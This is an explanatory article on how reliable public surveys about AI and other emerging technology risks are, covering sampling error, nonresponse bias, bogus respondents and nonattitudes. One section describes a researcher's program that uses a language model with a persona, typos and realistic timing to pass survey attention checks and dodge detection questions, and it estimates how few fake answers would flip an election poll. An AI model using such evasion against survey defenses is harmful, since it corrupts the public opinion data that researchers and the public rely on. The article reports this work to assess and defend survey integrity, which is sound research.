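# How reliable are public opinion surveys on emerging technology risks

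## What a survey on technology risk measures

In a public opinion survey on technology risk, researchers ask a sample of people, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, about a new technology and use their answers to estimate what a whole population thinks. Researchers have surveyed the public about nuclear power, genetically modified food and nanotechnology, and in the early 2020s many turned to artificial intelligence (AI). Universities, polling firms, companies and governments run such surveys. Journalists and officials mostly quote the topline, the headline percentage for one question.

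Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on September 30, found that 73% said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This included 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The 73% figure is good evidence that most Americans will express at least some concern when a pollster raises the possibility. It doesn't measure how likely they think the threat is, how often they think about it, or what they would give up to reduce it.

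### Feelings, beliefs and demands

People who cite a survey on technology risk may be using it to show how the public feels about a technology, what the public expects to happen, or what policies the public wants. Checking whether the survey is correct requires a different test for each.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026 it found that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 50% a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). The answer is close to a pure feeling, so nobody can prove it wrong. The test here is stability, meaning whether the same people answer the same way a few months later, because a feeling that depends on the day of the interview is of little use.

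For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed the same 1,241 people in February and March and again in June and July. One question asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. Individual answers therefore shifted a fair amount in four months, but most of the shifts cancelled out. The share expecting a negative impact was 41.9% in the first full sample and 39.5% in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

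The same survey shows why unstable answers are not always a fault. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and the correlation for that question was lower, at 0.55. Nearly all the respondents took part both times, so the rise came from people changing their answers, mostly in one direction, and not from a change in who answered. A low correlation can result from careless answering or from real changes of mind, and the correlation alone cannot distinguish between them.

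Events can prove a belief about the future wrong. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, which Lakshya Jain described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Nobody will be able to check that prediction in time for the result to matter. Predictions about nearer events are easier to check. If people expect deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered video, images or audio showing a person doing or saying what they did not) to sway an election, researchers can study afterward whether the deepfakes did.

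People who tell a survey they want a policy may not act on that preference. Quinnipiac found that 86% favor making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and the headline of Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Respondents give up nothing by answering this way. Their behavior, above all how they vote, would confirm these answers, but it can differ from what they tell pollsters. In Jain's poll, only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites research that found a similar gap for products: people were consistently less willing to use autonomous AI applications themselves than to support policies allowing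 them.

The headline figure of 73% is hard to interpret. "Concerned" describes a feeling, while "could potentially threaten" describes a possibility that respondents may or may not believe in. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand might reasonably be very concerned, given the stakes, while someone who thinks it is almost certain might have given up worrying. The figure is therefore not a forecast, and it is even less of a mandate for any particular law.

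### Reliability and validity

Survey researchers judge a measure by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how consistently a survey gives the same result when it is repeated or when small, irrelevant details change. Validity is how well an answer measures what it is said to measure. A very unreliable measure cannot be valid, because an answer that changes at random does not measure much of anything. But a reliable measure can still be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy.

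Self-reported knowledge of AI behaves rather like that scale. In the summer of 2026, researchers surveyed 5,154 American adults for Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Fifty-nine percent said they understood the basics of how AI works. The researchers then had respondents judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, roughly what a coin would manage if "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only choices. Among daily users 82% claimed to understand the basics, and their average score was 49%. If the researchers went back to those daily users next month, probably about four in five would make the same claim, since people who use a tool every day tend to go on feeling familiar with it. The result would be reliable. As a measure of knowledge it would still be close to worthless, because a 23-point difference in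 claimed understanding goes with a one-point difference in score. What the question picks up is confidence. (It might be a valid measure of that.)

*Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from the same month, gives some support to Quinnipiac's topline result. It found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. It is reassuring that the two polls point in the same direction, but harm to people falls well short of a threat to human survival, so the CBS result does not confirm Quinnipiac's figure of 73 percent.

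### Where error enters

Error can enter a survey at several stages. Pollsters first choose whom to try to reach. Quinnipiac's interviewers call random landline and cell phone numbers, while many online surveys draw on people who signed up to take surveys. Most of the people contacted do not take part, and those who do may differ from the rest. The wording of the question also matters, since agreeing that something "could potentially" happen commits a person to very little. And somebody who has never considered whether AI might end humanity has only a few seconds to form a view while the interviewer waits.

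Timing is the fifth point. Quinnipiac's own release begins by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and a poll in a quieter month might have come out differently. (Or it might not. Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life gave much the same result as in March.)

Finally, reporting can distort a survey's results. Two days after the release, International Business Times published *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), a headline that changed concern to fear. Almost half of those people had said only that they were somewhat concerned. Omission can mislead just as badly. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British survey by the Office for National Statistics in which 28% saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits than risks. A reader given only those two figures would correctly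 conclude that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, but would not learn that the largest group, 43%, thought risks and benefits were about equal.

### The margin of error

Pollsters usually attach a number to only one of these errors, the first, and only to the part of it that comes from chance. The margin of error is the range around a result that random sampling alone would produce, usually at 95% confidence. For a proportion p in a simple random sample of n people, it is

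1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, where 95% of the area lies within 1.96 standard errors of the center. For a sample of 1,000 people (n) and a result of 50% (p), p(1 − p) is 0.25, dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, and the square root of that is 0.0158. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.031, or about 3.1 percentage points. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of them would land within 3.1 points of the true figure. Pollsters quote the margin for 50% because it is widest there; at 73% the same sample gives 2.8 points. Because n is under the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

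Real polls have somewhat larger margins of error than the formula gives. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, and this weighting makes results less precise. The Annenberg survey had 1,320 respondents in its summer wave, for which the formula gives 2.7 points. Its design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design inflate the variance, was 1.67. Multiplying the margin by the square root of that, about 1.29, gives the 3.48 points that Annenberg reports. The survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported a similar margin in May, 3.4 points for 1,316 adults, including the design effect.

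A survey can also be wrong because the people who don't answer hold different views from those who do. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes a poll of 1,165 adults, drawn at random from a panel that the research organization NORC maintains, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The household recruitment rate was 24.9%, and 29.7% of the panel members invited to this poll completed it. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. The error from nonresponse equals the share of people who did not respond times the difference in opinion between respondents and nonrespondents. If, for illustration, 60% of respondents worry about AI and 55% of nonrespondents do, the unweighted poll would be too high by 0.926 × 5, or 4.6 points, which is more than the stated margin. Weighting would reduce this error to the extent that worry tracks age, education and the other traits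 in the weights, but interviewing ten times as many people at the same response rate would not.

The formula also doesn't account for bad questions, insincere or hasty answers, surveys run during unusual weeks, or misleading headlines. It assumes a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The Rutgers researchers used a nonprobability online sample, so the formula has no firm basis for their figures.

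### Split-ballot experiments

In March 2026 YouGov, a polling firm, found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, while 45% were not. The 41% is 32 points below Quinnipiac's figure six months later, a gap about ten times a typical margin of error. But Quinnipiac asked whether AI could threaten human survival, while YouGov asked about any technology actually ending it. The polls also differed in their dates and in how they reached people. The two headline figures alone can't show which of these differences mattered.

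Pollsters can use a split-ballot experiment to test whether a change to a question affects the answers. They divide a single sample at random and give each half a version of the question that differs in only one way. Because the split is random, the halves should resemble each other in age, politics, mood and exposure to the news. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the question caused the difference. To explain the gap between Quinnipiac's and YouGov's results, a pollster might ask half the sample about "AI" and half about "a technology", then run a second experiment comparing "could" with "will".

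Sometimes the wording of a question hardly matters. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked which applications use the technology, varying the term between "AI", "robots" and "AI and robots". Dreksler and colleagues report that the responses differed little, and suggest that the public had overlapping ideas of AI and robots. The survey predates ChatGPT, and they expect that the association between them may have shifted since.

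When a split ballot gives two groups of 500 people different wordings of a question, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is 1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or 6.2 points, twice the margin for the whole sample of 1,000. An ordinary poll will therefore usually miss wording effects of three or four points. Even when a split ballot detects a difference, it cannot show which wording comes closer to what people think.

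### The state of AI polling

Most measures used in surveys about AI have had little testing for validity or reliability, Dreksler and colleagues reported in January 2025. They drew on a database of 1,872 survey items from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. Just over half of the surveys dated from 2022 and 2023. They call the field "pre-paradigmatic" because researchers have no shared theory of attitudes to AI and no agreed way of measuring them. Only about 35% of the measures combine several questions into an index, a standard way to average out the noise in single answers, and only 11% of questions offer a "don't know" option.

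The review found few trackers, which are surveys that ask comparable samples the same questions year after year. A German tracker surveyed about 1,000 people each month from 2020 to 2024. British government departments ran two that covered a few years each, and the Office for National Statistics had started asking about AI every two weeks. The review found none for the United States. This slightly understates the US record, since Pew asked Americans its excited-or-concerned question in August 2024 and has repeated it each year since. Still, one question a year provides little information about opinion on a technology that changes this fast, and the two-point rise between 2025 and 2026 is too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

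The questions in the database are also lopsided in content, with 88% about what people know or think about AI, 7% about behavior and 4% about emotions. Researchers have therefore collected many opinions but little of the evidence on behavior that would test a demand for policy. They have also seldom checked their questions with respondents. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys on AI and found that 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage, when researchers could learn that respondents understand a question differently than intended. The median sample was 607 people, which would give a margin of error of about 4 points under simple random sampling. Few AI surveys come close to meeting that condition, and Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% use probability samples.

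## Who answers, and whether they are real

Of the 112 AI opinion studies whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues tallied, only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% recruited people online and used quotas or weights to make the sample look more like the population, and 43% recruited online and did neither. These figures describe academic research better than commercial polling, since 92% of the surveys in the database came from academic publications. Of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 14 claimed a representative sample, but the papers used the term inconsistently, so the label doesn't help readers much in telling these studies apart.

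### How pollsters build a sample

A pollster needs a list that covers nearly everyone to draw a probability sample. Pew picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by mail, so nobody can volunteer. Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, explains this process in Pew Research Center's *Q&A*. People who join the panel answer fewer than two surveys a month on average, online or by phone. For a survey on AI in February, Pew Research Center (2026) paid them $5 to $15 each, depending on how hard their part of the population is to reach.

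Pew then weights the answers in stages (Pew Research Center, 2026). Each panelist starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of being recruited, so someone with half the usual chance counts double. Pew adjusts these weights until the panel matches the population on known traits, then repeats this for the people who complete a particular survey. For instance, if people without a college degree are 60% of adults but only 50% of a sample, each of them gets a weight of 1.2 and each graduate gets 0.8.

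An opt-in panel is made up of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for small payments and often through a banner ad or social media post. The pollster may set quotas, such as a fixed number of women over 65, and may weight the results to match the population. But the pollster can't calculate a base weight, because nobody knows what chance each person had of joining, and so has to assume that within each group the people who signed up think like the people who didn't. Probability polls rely on a similar assumption about people who don't respond, who can be the large majority of those sampled. AP-NORC's July poll had a cumulative response rate of 7.4%.

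### Why a large sample does not cure a biased one

In 2021 researchers had a rare chance to check surveys against the US government's count of Covid-19 vaccinations. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and by May it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 responses per wave, from a probability panel, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

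The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, had already derived an identity that explains how this can happen:

error = ρ × √( (1 − f) / f ) × σ

A survey's error, the sample average minus the population average, equals ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ. Here ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and holding the opinion, f is the share of the population that answers, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion. The formula is an algebraic identity. Suppose each person gets a 1 if they answer and a 0 if they don't. The error equals the covariance between those numbers and people's opinions, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times σ times the standard deviation of the ones and zeros, which is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives the formula.

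Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, half of whom worry about AI, and a survey gets answers from 11.5% of the worried people and 8.5% of the others, or 1,000 responses. Then f is 0.1 and the middle term is √(0.9/0.1) = 3. For a yes-or-no question, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which here is 0.5. The correlation between worrying and answering is only 0.05, but the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the survey reports that 57.5% of adults worry about AI instead of 50%.

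In a country of 250 million, a sample of 1,000 is such a small share that the middle term is about 500. A correlation of 0.001 would then put the result off by 25 points. Random selection keeps the correlation to about 1/√N, where N is the population size, or 0.00006 here. Multiplying that by 500 and 0.5 gives 1.6 points, the usual standard error for 1,000 people.

Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large 2016 election survey and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. With answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, that correlation produces an error of 2.5 points, as large as the typical error of a random sample of 400. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 points for 2.3 million answers.

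Nobody can calculate ρ without knowing the true answer, and there is no official count of people who worry about AI. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, also objects that the correlation leaves out errors other than sampling bias and cannot show whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends. A constant bias would not distort a trend, but the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so its trend was wrong too.

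### Heavy technology users

People who sign up for surveys online are probably keener on technology than average, which matters more for a poll about AI than for one about road repairs. NORC argues that convenience samples miss people who use digital technology less, but it gives no estimate of the gap when it makes this argument, and it runs a competing probability panel.

GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* reports on 2023 data about AI from a German panel. Members recruited through Meta, the owner of Facebook, used ChatGPT more often than members recruited from a random-sample survey, but the difference was small. This is reassuring, although both groups had agreed to join the panel, and people who avoid panels altogether may differ more from both groups.

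A moderate excess of AI users in a poll's sample would shift the overall level of worry about AI less than one might expect. If the sample had 10 percentage points too many users, and users were 20 points less likely to worry than non-users, the poll would understate worry by 2 points. But its estimate of how many people use AI would be off by the full 10 points.

### Bogus respondents

Weighting cannot correct for insincere answers. Bogus respondents are people or programs that answer surveys insincerely, often to collect the payment. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) looked for them in more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. They flagged anyone who took the survey repeatedly, reported living abroad, gave several written answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. When asked what leaders in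 Washington should get done, for example, some respondents pasted in passages from biographies of George Washington. Flagged interviews made up 4% to 7% of those from the opt-in sources and 1% of those from two panels recruited from random samples of addresses.

Standard checks caught few of the bogus respondents, since 84% passed an attention check and 87% passed a check for answering too fast. They also tended to give positive answers. Seventy-eight percent approved of Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Obamacare, a rare combination among actual voters. Opt-in polls that ask whether people favor a new AI rule therefore probably overstate support by a few points.

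Bogus respondents distort estimates of rare opinions the most. Suppose 5% of a sample answers a yes-or-no question at random and the true share of yes answers is 1%. The poll's estimate will be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.5%. If the bogus respondents all say yes, it will be about 6%. With random answers, a true figure of 73% drops only to about 72%. General concern about AI is much too common for bogus respondents to explain. But if an opt-in poll found that 4% of adults considered a chatbot their closest friend, the true share might be close to zero.

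Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a December 2023 opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov, which reported that one in five Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. The finding made international news. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that when Pew asked its own panel the same question, word for word, 3% of under-30s agreed. A 5% share of bogus respondents can't explain that gap. To turn 3% into 20%, about 18% of the supposed under-30s would have to be bogus if all of them agreed with the statement, or about 36% if they answered at random.

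Such a concentration is plausible because bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly to get past screening questions. In an earlier opt-in survey by Pew, 12% of adults under 30 said they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share rounds to zero. Claims about young people's views on AI therefore deserve particular suspicion when they come from an opt-in poll.

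### Surveys answered by AI

The bogus respondents of 2019 were detectable because they answered carelessly, which a language model can avoid. The political scientist Sean Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes online surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. A prompt of about 500 words gives the model a persona with an age, income, education and home state. The program stores its earlier answers to stay consistent, takes a realistic amount of time to read, and makes occasional typing mistakes. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 attempts. When questions tried to expose it with tasks that are too hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, it declined 97.7% of the time.

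Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated how many fake answers would have changed the leader. It took between 10 and 52, and giving the new leader an advantage larger than the margin of error took 55 to 97. The numbers are small because the race was close, and a one-point lead in a sample of that size is only 16 people. A lopsided result is much harder to overturn. In a poll of 1,600 people where 73% are concerned about AI, it would take 736 fake answers to bring that share down to half.

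Westwood calculated this without infiltrating any of the polls. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing the checks in one survey is far easier than surviving in a managed panel, where companies verify devices and track accounts over time. They also complain that he withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. The objection is still fair, since the paper shows what a program can do once it reaches a survey but not how many such programs exist.

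Two attempts to measure how many survey responses come from AI disagree. A study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released its detector. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave the tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk. People who paste in text can also fail, so these rates are not a count of AI programs, and most of the platform samples had only 100 or 200 respondents. But both studies found the highest rate on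 Mechanical Turk, which suggests that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

The tests by Zhang and colleagues caught every fully autonomous program except one, whose designer knew the tests in advance. That program cost $6.23 per survey to run and earned $1, so nobody would use it to make money, but someone who wanted to change a poll's result might accept the loss. Westwood needed at most 52 fake answers to flip a poll, which would cost about $324 at that price. The person would also have to create accounts and get them into the sample.

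Contamination is a particular problem for surveys about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The Mechanical Turk sample looked far more tolerant than the in-person sample, but the two groups no longer differed significantly after the researchers removed the suspect answers.

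Address-based panels are much harder to attack because the pollster chooses the participants. Kennedy of Pew adds that cheating on them also earns far less. Five fake accounts that each take 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey could earn $30,000 a month on opt-in panels, while a Pew panelist who had AI answer everything would earn about $22.

### Silicon sampling

Some companies deliberately use language models instead of human respondents, a method called silicon sampling. They give a model a demographic profile, such as a white, college-educated woman in Utah who earns $70,000, and have it answer a survey question as that person. They repeat this for thousands of profiles and add up the answers. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the finding came from respondents simulated by the start-up Aaru. Axios later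 added a note disclosing this. In *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, Weatherby and Recht called the findings "made up".

Aaru's founders defend the method by saying their simulations are faster, cheaper and more accurate than polls. Ben Warner, a co-founder of a similar company called Electric Twin, instead told Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's forecasting site, that simulations and polls are different tools, and that academics who get poor results are using cruder methods than his. Speed and cost are not in dispute, but the public evidence on accuracy is weak. FlowingData (2025) reports that G. Elliott Morris and the survey firm Verasight found that models' estimates of Trump's approval and voting intentions differed from the real figures by 4 to 23 points, and that the models almost never answered "don't know". Verasight has a commercial interest in this result because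 it sells surveys of humans, and the models tested are now old.

Better models would not solve the main problem, which is that a simulation collects no new information about the public. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that simulations are "severely lacking" on novel questions, where models have few published polls to learn from. Many questions about technology risk are novel in this way. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months. A company relying on simulations would have needed a real poll to check whether its simulations reflected the change. Aaru does feed its simulated people current news, which may help.

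Pew refuses to use AI estimates of opinion for reporting. Kennedy says Pew's own experiments and other studies found that these estimates stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate disagreement. She adds that models may improve, but the point of a poll is to ask real people.

### The record of careful polls

The best available evidence suggests that probability polls are still fairly accurate, despite response rates in single digits. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults from three probability panels and three opt-in sources. Across 28 benchmarks with known or well-measured answers, the average error was 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The worst probability panel was off by 3.0. Pew runs one of the panels, but Axios-Ipsos also did well that year in a test that outside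 academics designed.

Random selection does not guarantee an accurate survey. The Census Bureau drew households at random for the vaccination survey that was off by 14 points, but it could contact only the roughly 81% for which it had a phone number or email address. Kennedy acknowledges that some probability polls in recent elections were "way off" because of poor weighting. Opt-in polls can be about as accurate as probability polls when the question is a common one, such as whether people approve of the president, and the result covers all adults.

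Researchers can still get good samples for questions about AI if they pay for them. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, surveyed 2,015 people about their use of AI in October through the same Ipsos panel that had tracked vaccinations so well. Using AI is a behavior, like getting vaccinated, and people generally know whether they have done it. The benchmark tests are weaker evidence of accuracy for questions on which respondents may have had no opinion until they were asked.

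## How people form an opinion about a technology they barely know

A nonattitude is a survey answer from someone who had no opinion before being asked. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how common nonattitudes are. Their debate was about questions on housing and foreign aid, but the problem should be worse for a new technology, because most people know even less about it.

### Why the same person gives different answers

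*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

As a pessimistic case, suppose that a share a of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else flips a coin at each interview. The share giving the same answer twice is then a + (1 − a)/2. If that share is 65%, a must be 0.3, so 70% of people would be guessing. More than half of the matching answers (35 of every 65) would then match only by chance.

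Converse had some reason to take seriously the idea that people either hold a fixed opinion or guess. Answers from the first round predicted those in the third about as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the match should have been weaker after four years than after two. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review of the debate, describes a stricter test. If the idea is right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their second and third answers should be unrelated. The data fit this prediction almost perfectly for a question on housing and electric power, and fairly closely for the others. Converse treated the strict split between fixed opinions and guesses as an extreme case, and he later wrote of opinions as more or less settled. But if he was broadly right, most answers about an unfamiliar technology reveal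 nothing about the people who give them, and many respondents would admit to having no opinion if the pollster let them.

Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews in 1975 and reached a different conclusion, which Smith quotes: "Measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents." In Achen's account, people have stable attitudes, but vague questions measure them with a random error that is new each time. Because these errors don't accumulate, his account also explains why answers were no less consistent after four years than after two. If he is right, opinions on AI would be more stable than they look in polls, and a clearer question, or an average over several questions, would measure them better.

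The Annenberg survey shows how hard it is to choose between Converse's view and Achen's. Answers to its question about AI's future impact had a correlation of 0.64 between the two interviews. If nobody really changed their mind in between, Converse's view would mean that very roughly 64% of people had a settled opinion and the rest were guessing. Achen's view would mean that everyone had a settled opinion and 36% of the variation in the answers was noise.

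Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, summed up the dispute over what causes noise in survey answers as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions" and found both explanations incomplete. Vague questions can't easily explain why answers shift in a predictable direction when only the context changes. During the Cold War, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing if the interviewer had first asked about American reporters in Russia.

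*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) models a survey answer as an average of the "considerations" that come to mind, which are reasons for favoring one side of an issue. Most people hold considerations on both sides. Which ones they recall is partly chance, though they are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently. Someone who rarely thinks about an issue may recall only one consideration, which then decides the answer.

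A woman who has six reasons to welcome AI and four to fear it, and who answers a survey question based on one of them at random, would answer favorably 60% of the time. Her answers in two interviews would match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more often than two coin flips. Yet large surveys of people like her would consistently find about 60% in favor. If a week of alarming news made each fear twice as likely to come to mind as each reason to welcome AI, the chance of a favorable answer would fall to 6/(6 + 8), or 43%. Support would drop 17 points even though nobody had acquired a new reason for or against AI.

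The model predicts that overall survey results on a new technology can be stable in quiet periods and jump when something happens, even if individual answers are unstable throughout. It also suggests that individual answers should become steadier, though not necessarily more favorable, as people get to know the technology, because they will recall more reasons at once.

Zaller and Feldman tested the model on three questions about government spending, jobs and aid to Black Americans, interviewing 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June. They had half the respondents talk about the ideas in each question before answering it. Roughly 75% of these people expressed at least some conflict. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

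What people said also correlated with the answers they chose, at about 0.40 when they talked before answering and 0.70 when they talked after. The higher figure may partly reflect people justifying an answer they had just given. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to errors in recording the answers, and they accept that neither correlation proves that the thoughts caused the answers. Still, their model accounts for more of the evidence than rival models do.

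Twenty years later, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, stood by the core of the model but thought he had neglected opinions that political leaders can't easily shape and that people may struggle to express in a survey. Technology polls can miss such opinions too, because someone with a lasting unease about machines that make decisions may still give inconsistent answers to every specific question about AI.

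### Opinions about laws that do not exist

George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested for nonattitudes by asking Americans whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had made up. In a series of surveys on this and other invented or obscure laws, 20% to 40% of respondents gave an opinion, HuffPost's *Beware* reports. In one experiment, 24% gave an opinion on the act when asked the ordinary version of the question, but only 4% did when Bishop's team added the option "haven't thought much about this issue". Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) concluded in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* that people give such answers largely because the interview pressures them to say something.

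The answers are not random, however. HuffPost and YouGov repeated the question online in 2013 with "unsure" as an option, and 15% gave an opinion. They told another group that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, and 39% of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3% of Democrats. When they attributed the idea to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. Respondents knew nothing about the act, so they answered according to whether they distrusted the politicians named in the question.

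Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found the same kind of reasoning in Britain. They asked about two invented bills, and 15% of respondents took a side on the Monetary Control Bill and 11% on the Agricultural Trade Bill. Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the trade bill, and Sturgis and Smith thought this was probably because they took it to be about aid and debt relief for poor countries. People who said they were interested in politics gave opinions more often, while those who did well on a short political quiz gave them less often, though this effect was weaker. These results fit Zaller's model better than Converse's view that people guess, since respondents worked out what the question might mean and answered with the views they already had.

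People who have never heard of a bill can still express a real preference when asked about it, but the preference may not be about the bill. *Is Public Opinion an Illusion?* (2007), a reply to a book by Bishop, argues that even on obscure issues a well-designed question generally reveals meaningful collective preferences. The 39% of Republicans who opposed Obama's position on the Public Affairs Act did express a real preference, but it was about Obama, so it isn't evidence of what they thought of the Act. The same could easily happen with an AI bill if the question names the politician who proposed it.

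Some AI policies are nearly as obscure to the public as Bishop's law. In YouGov's *Policy Support*, 30% of respondents favored ending limits on where companies can sell American AI chips, 37% were against it, and 34% were undecided. In another YouGov poll, only 17% were undecided about AI tools in classrooms, presumably because people can imagine a classroom more easily than an export rule. If YouGov had left out the undecided option in the chip question, many of the 34% would probably have picked a side. Few questions about AI offer a "don't know" option, though Smith reports that offering one typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 points.

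Offering an explicit "don't know" option doesn't remove every vague answer. In a 2018 survey published by GovAI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how AI would affect the number of jobs. About a quarter said they didn't know. Respondents were randomly asked about the effect 10, 20 or 50 years ahead, and the time horizon made no detectable difference to their answers. One would expect forecasts for 50 years ahead to differ from forecasts for 10, so people were more likely expressing a general feeling about machines and work.

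### Labels for DNA

A large majority in a survey can mean little. In January 2015, Oklahoma State University's monthly Food Demand Survey asked about 1,000 Americans whether they supported various food policies, including a tax on sugary drinks and country-of-origin labels on meat. Just over 80% supported mandatory labels on foods containing DNA, which is nearly all food, and about 82% supported labels on genetically modified food.

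In a follow-up, *What Consumers Don't Know About Genetically Modified Food, and How That Affects Beliefs*, Brandon McFadden and Jayson Lusk (2016) surveyed another 1,000 or so people and again found that 80% favored labels on food containing DNA, while 84% favored labels on genetically modified food. About a third thought that tomatoes contain no genes unless someone has modified them.

A respondent going down a list of consumer protections may reasonably assume that nobody would propose a label without a reason, and loses nothing by supporting one. The 80% support for DNA labels therefore doesn't show that 80% of Americans are afraid of DNA, although news reports mostly treated it as a joke about public ignorance. The more serious problem is that if 80% support a label that would tell shoppers nothing, 82% or 84% support for labeling modified food is weak evidence of any specific worry about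 genetic modification. Some of those people surely did have such a worry, and how they vote on labels is better evidence of it. The 80% is also a good example of a reliable result with little validity, since two surveys a year or so apart produced almost exactly the same figure.

### Does information help?

In the 2000s, some researchers expected people to converge on a sensible view of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter, as they learned more about it. Few people had heard of nanotechnology, but most of those who said they were familiar with it thought its benefits outweighed its risks. The researchers therefore expected support to grow as familiarity spread.

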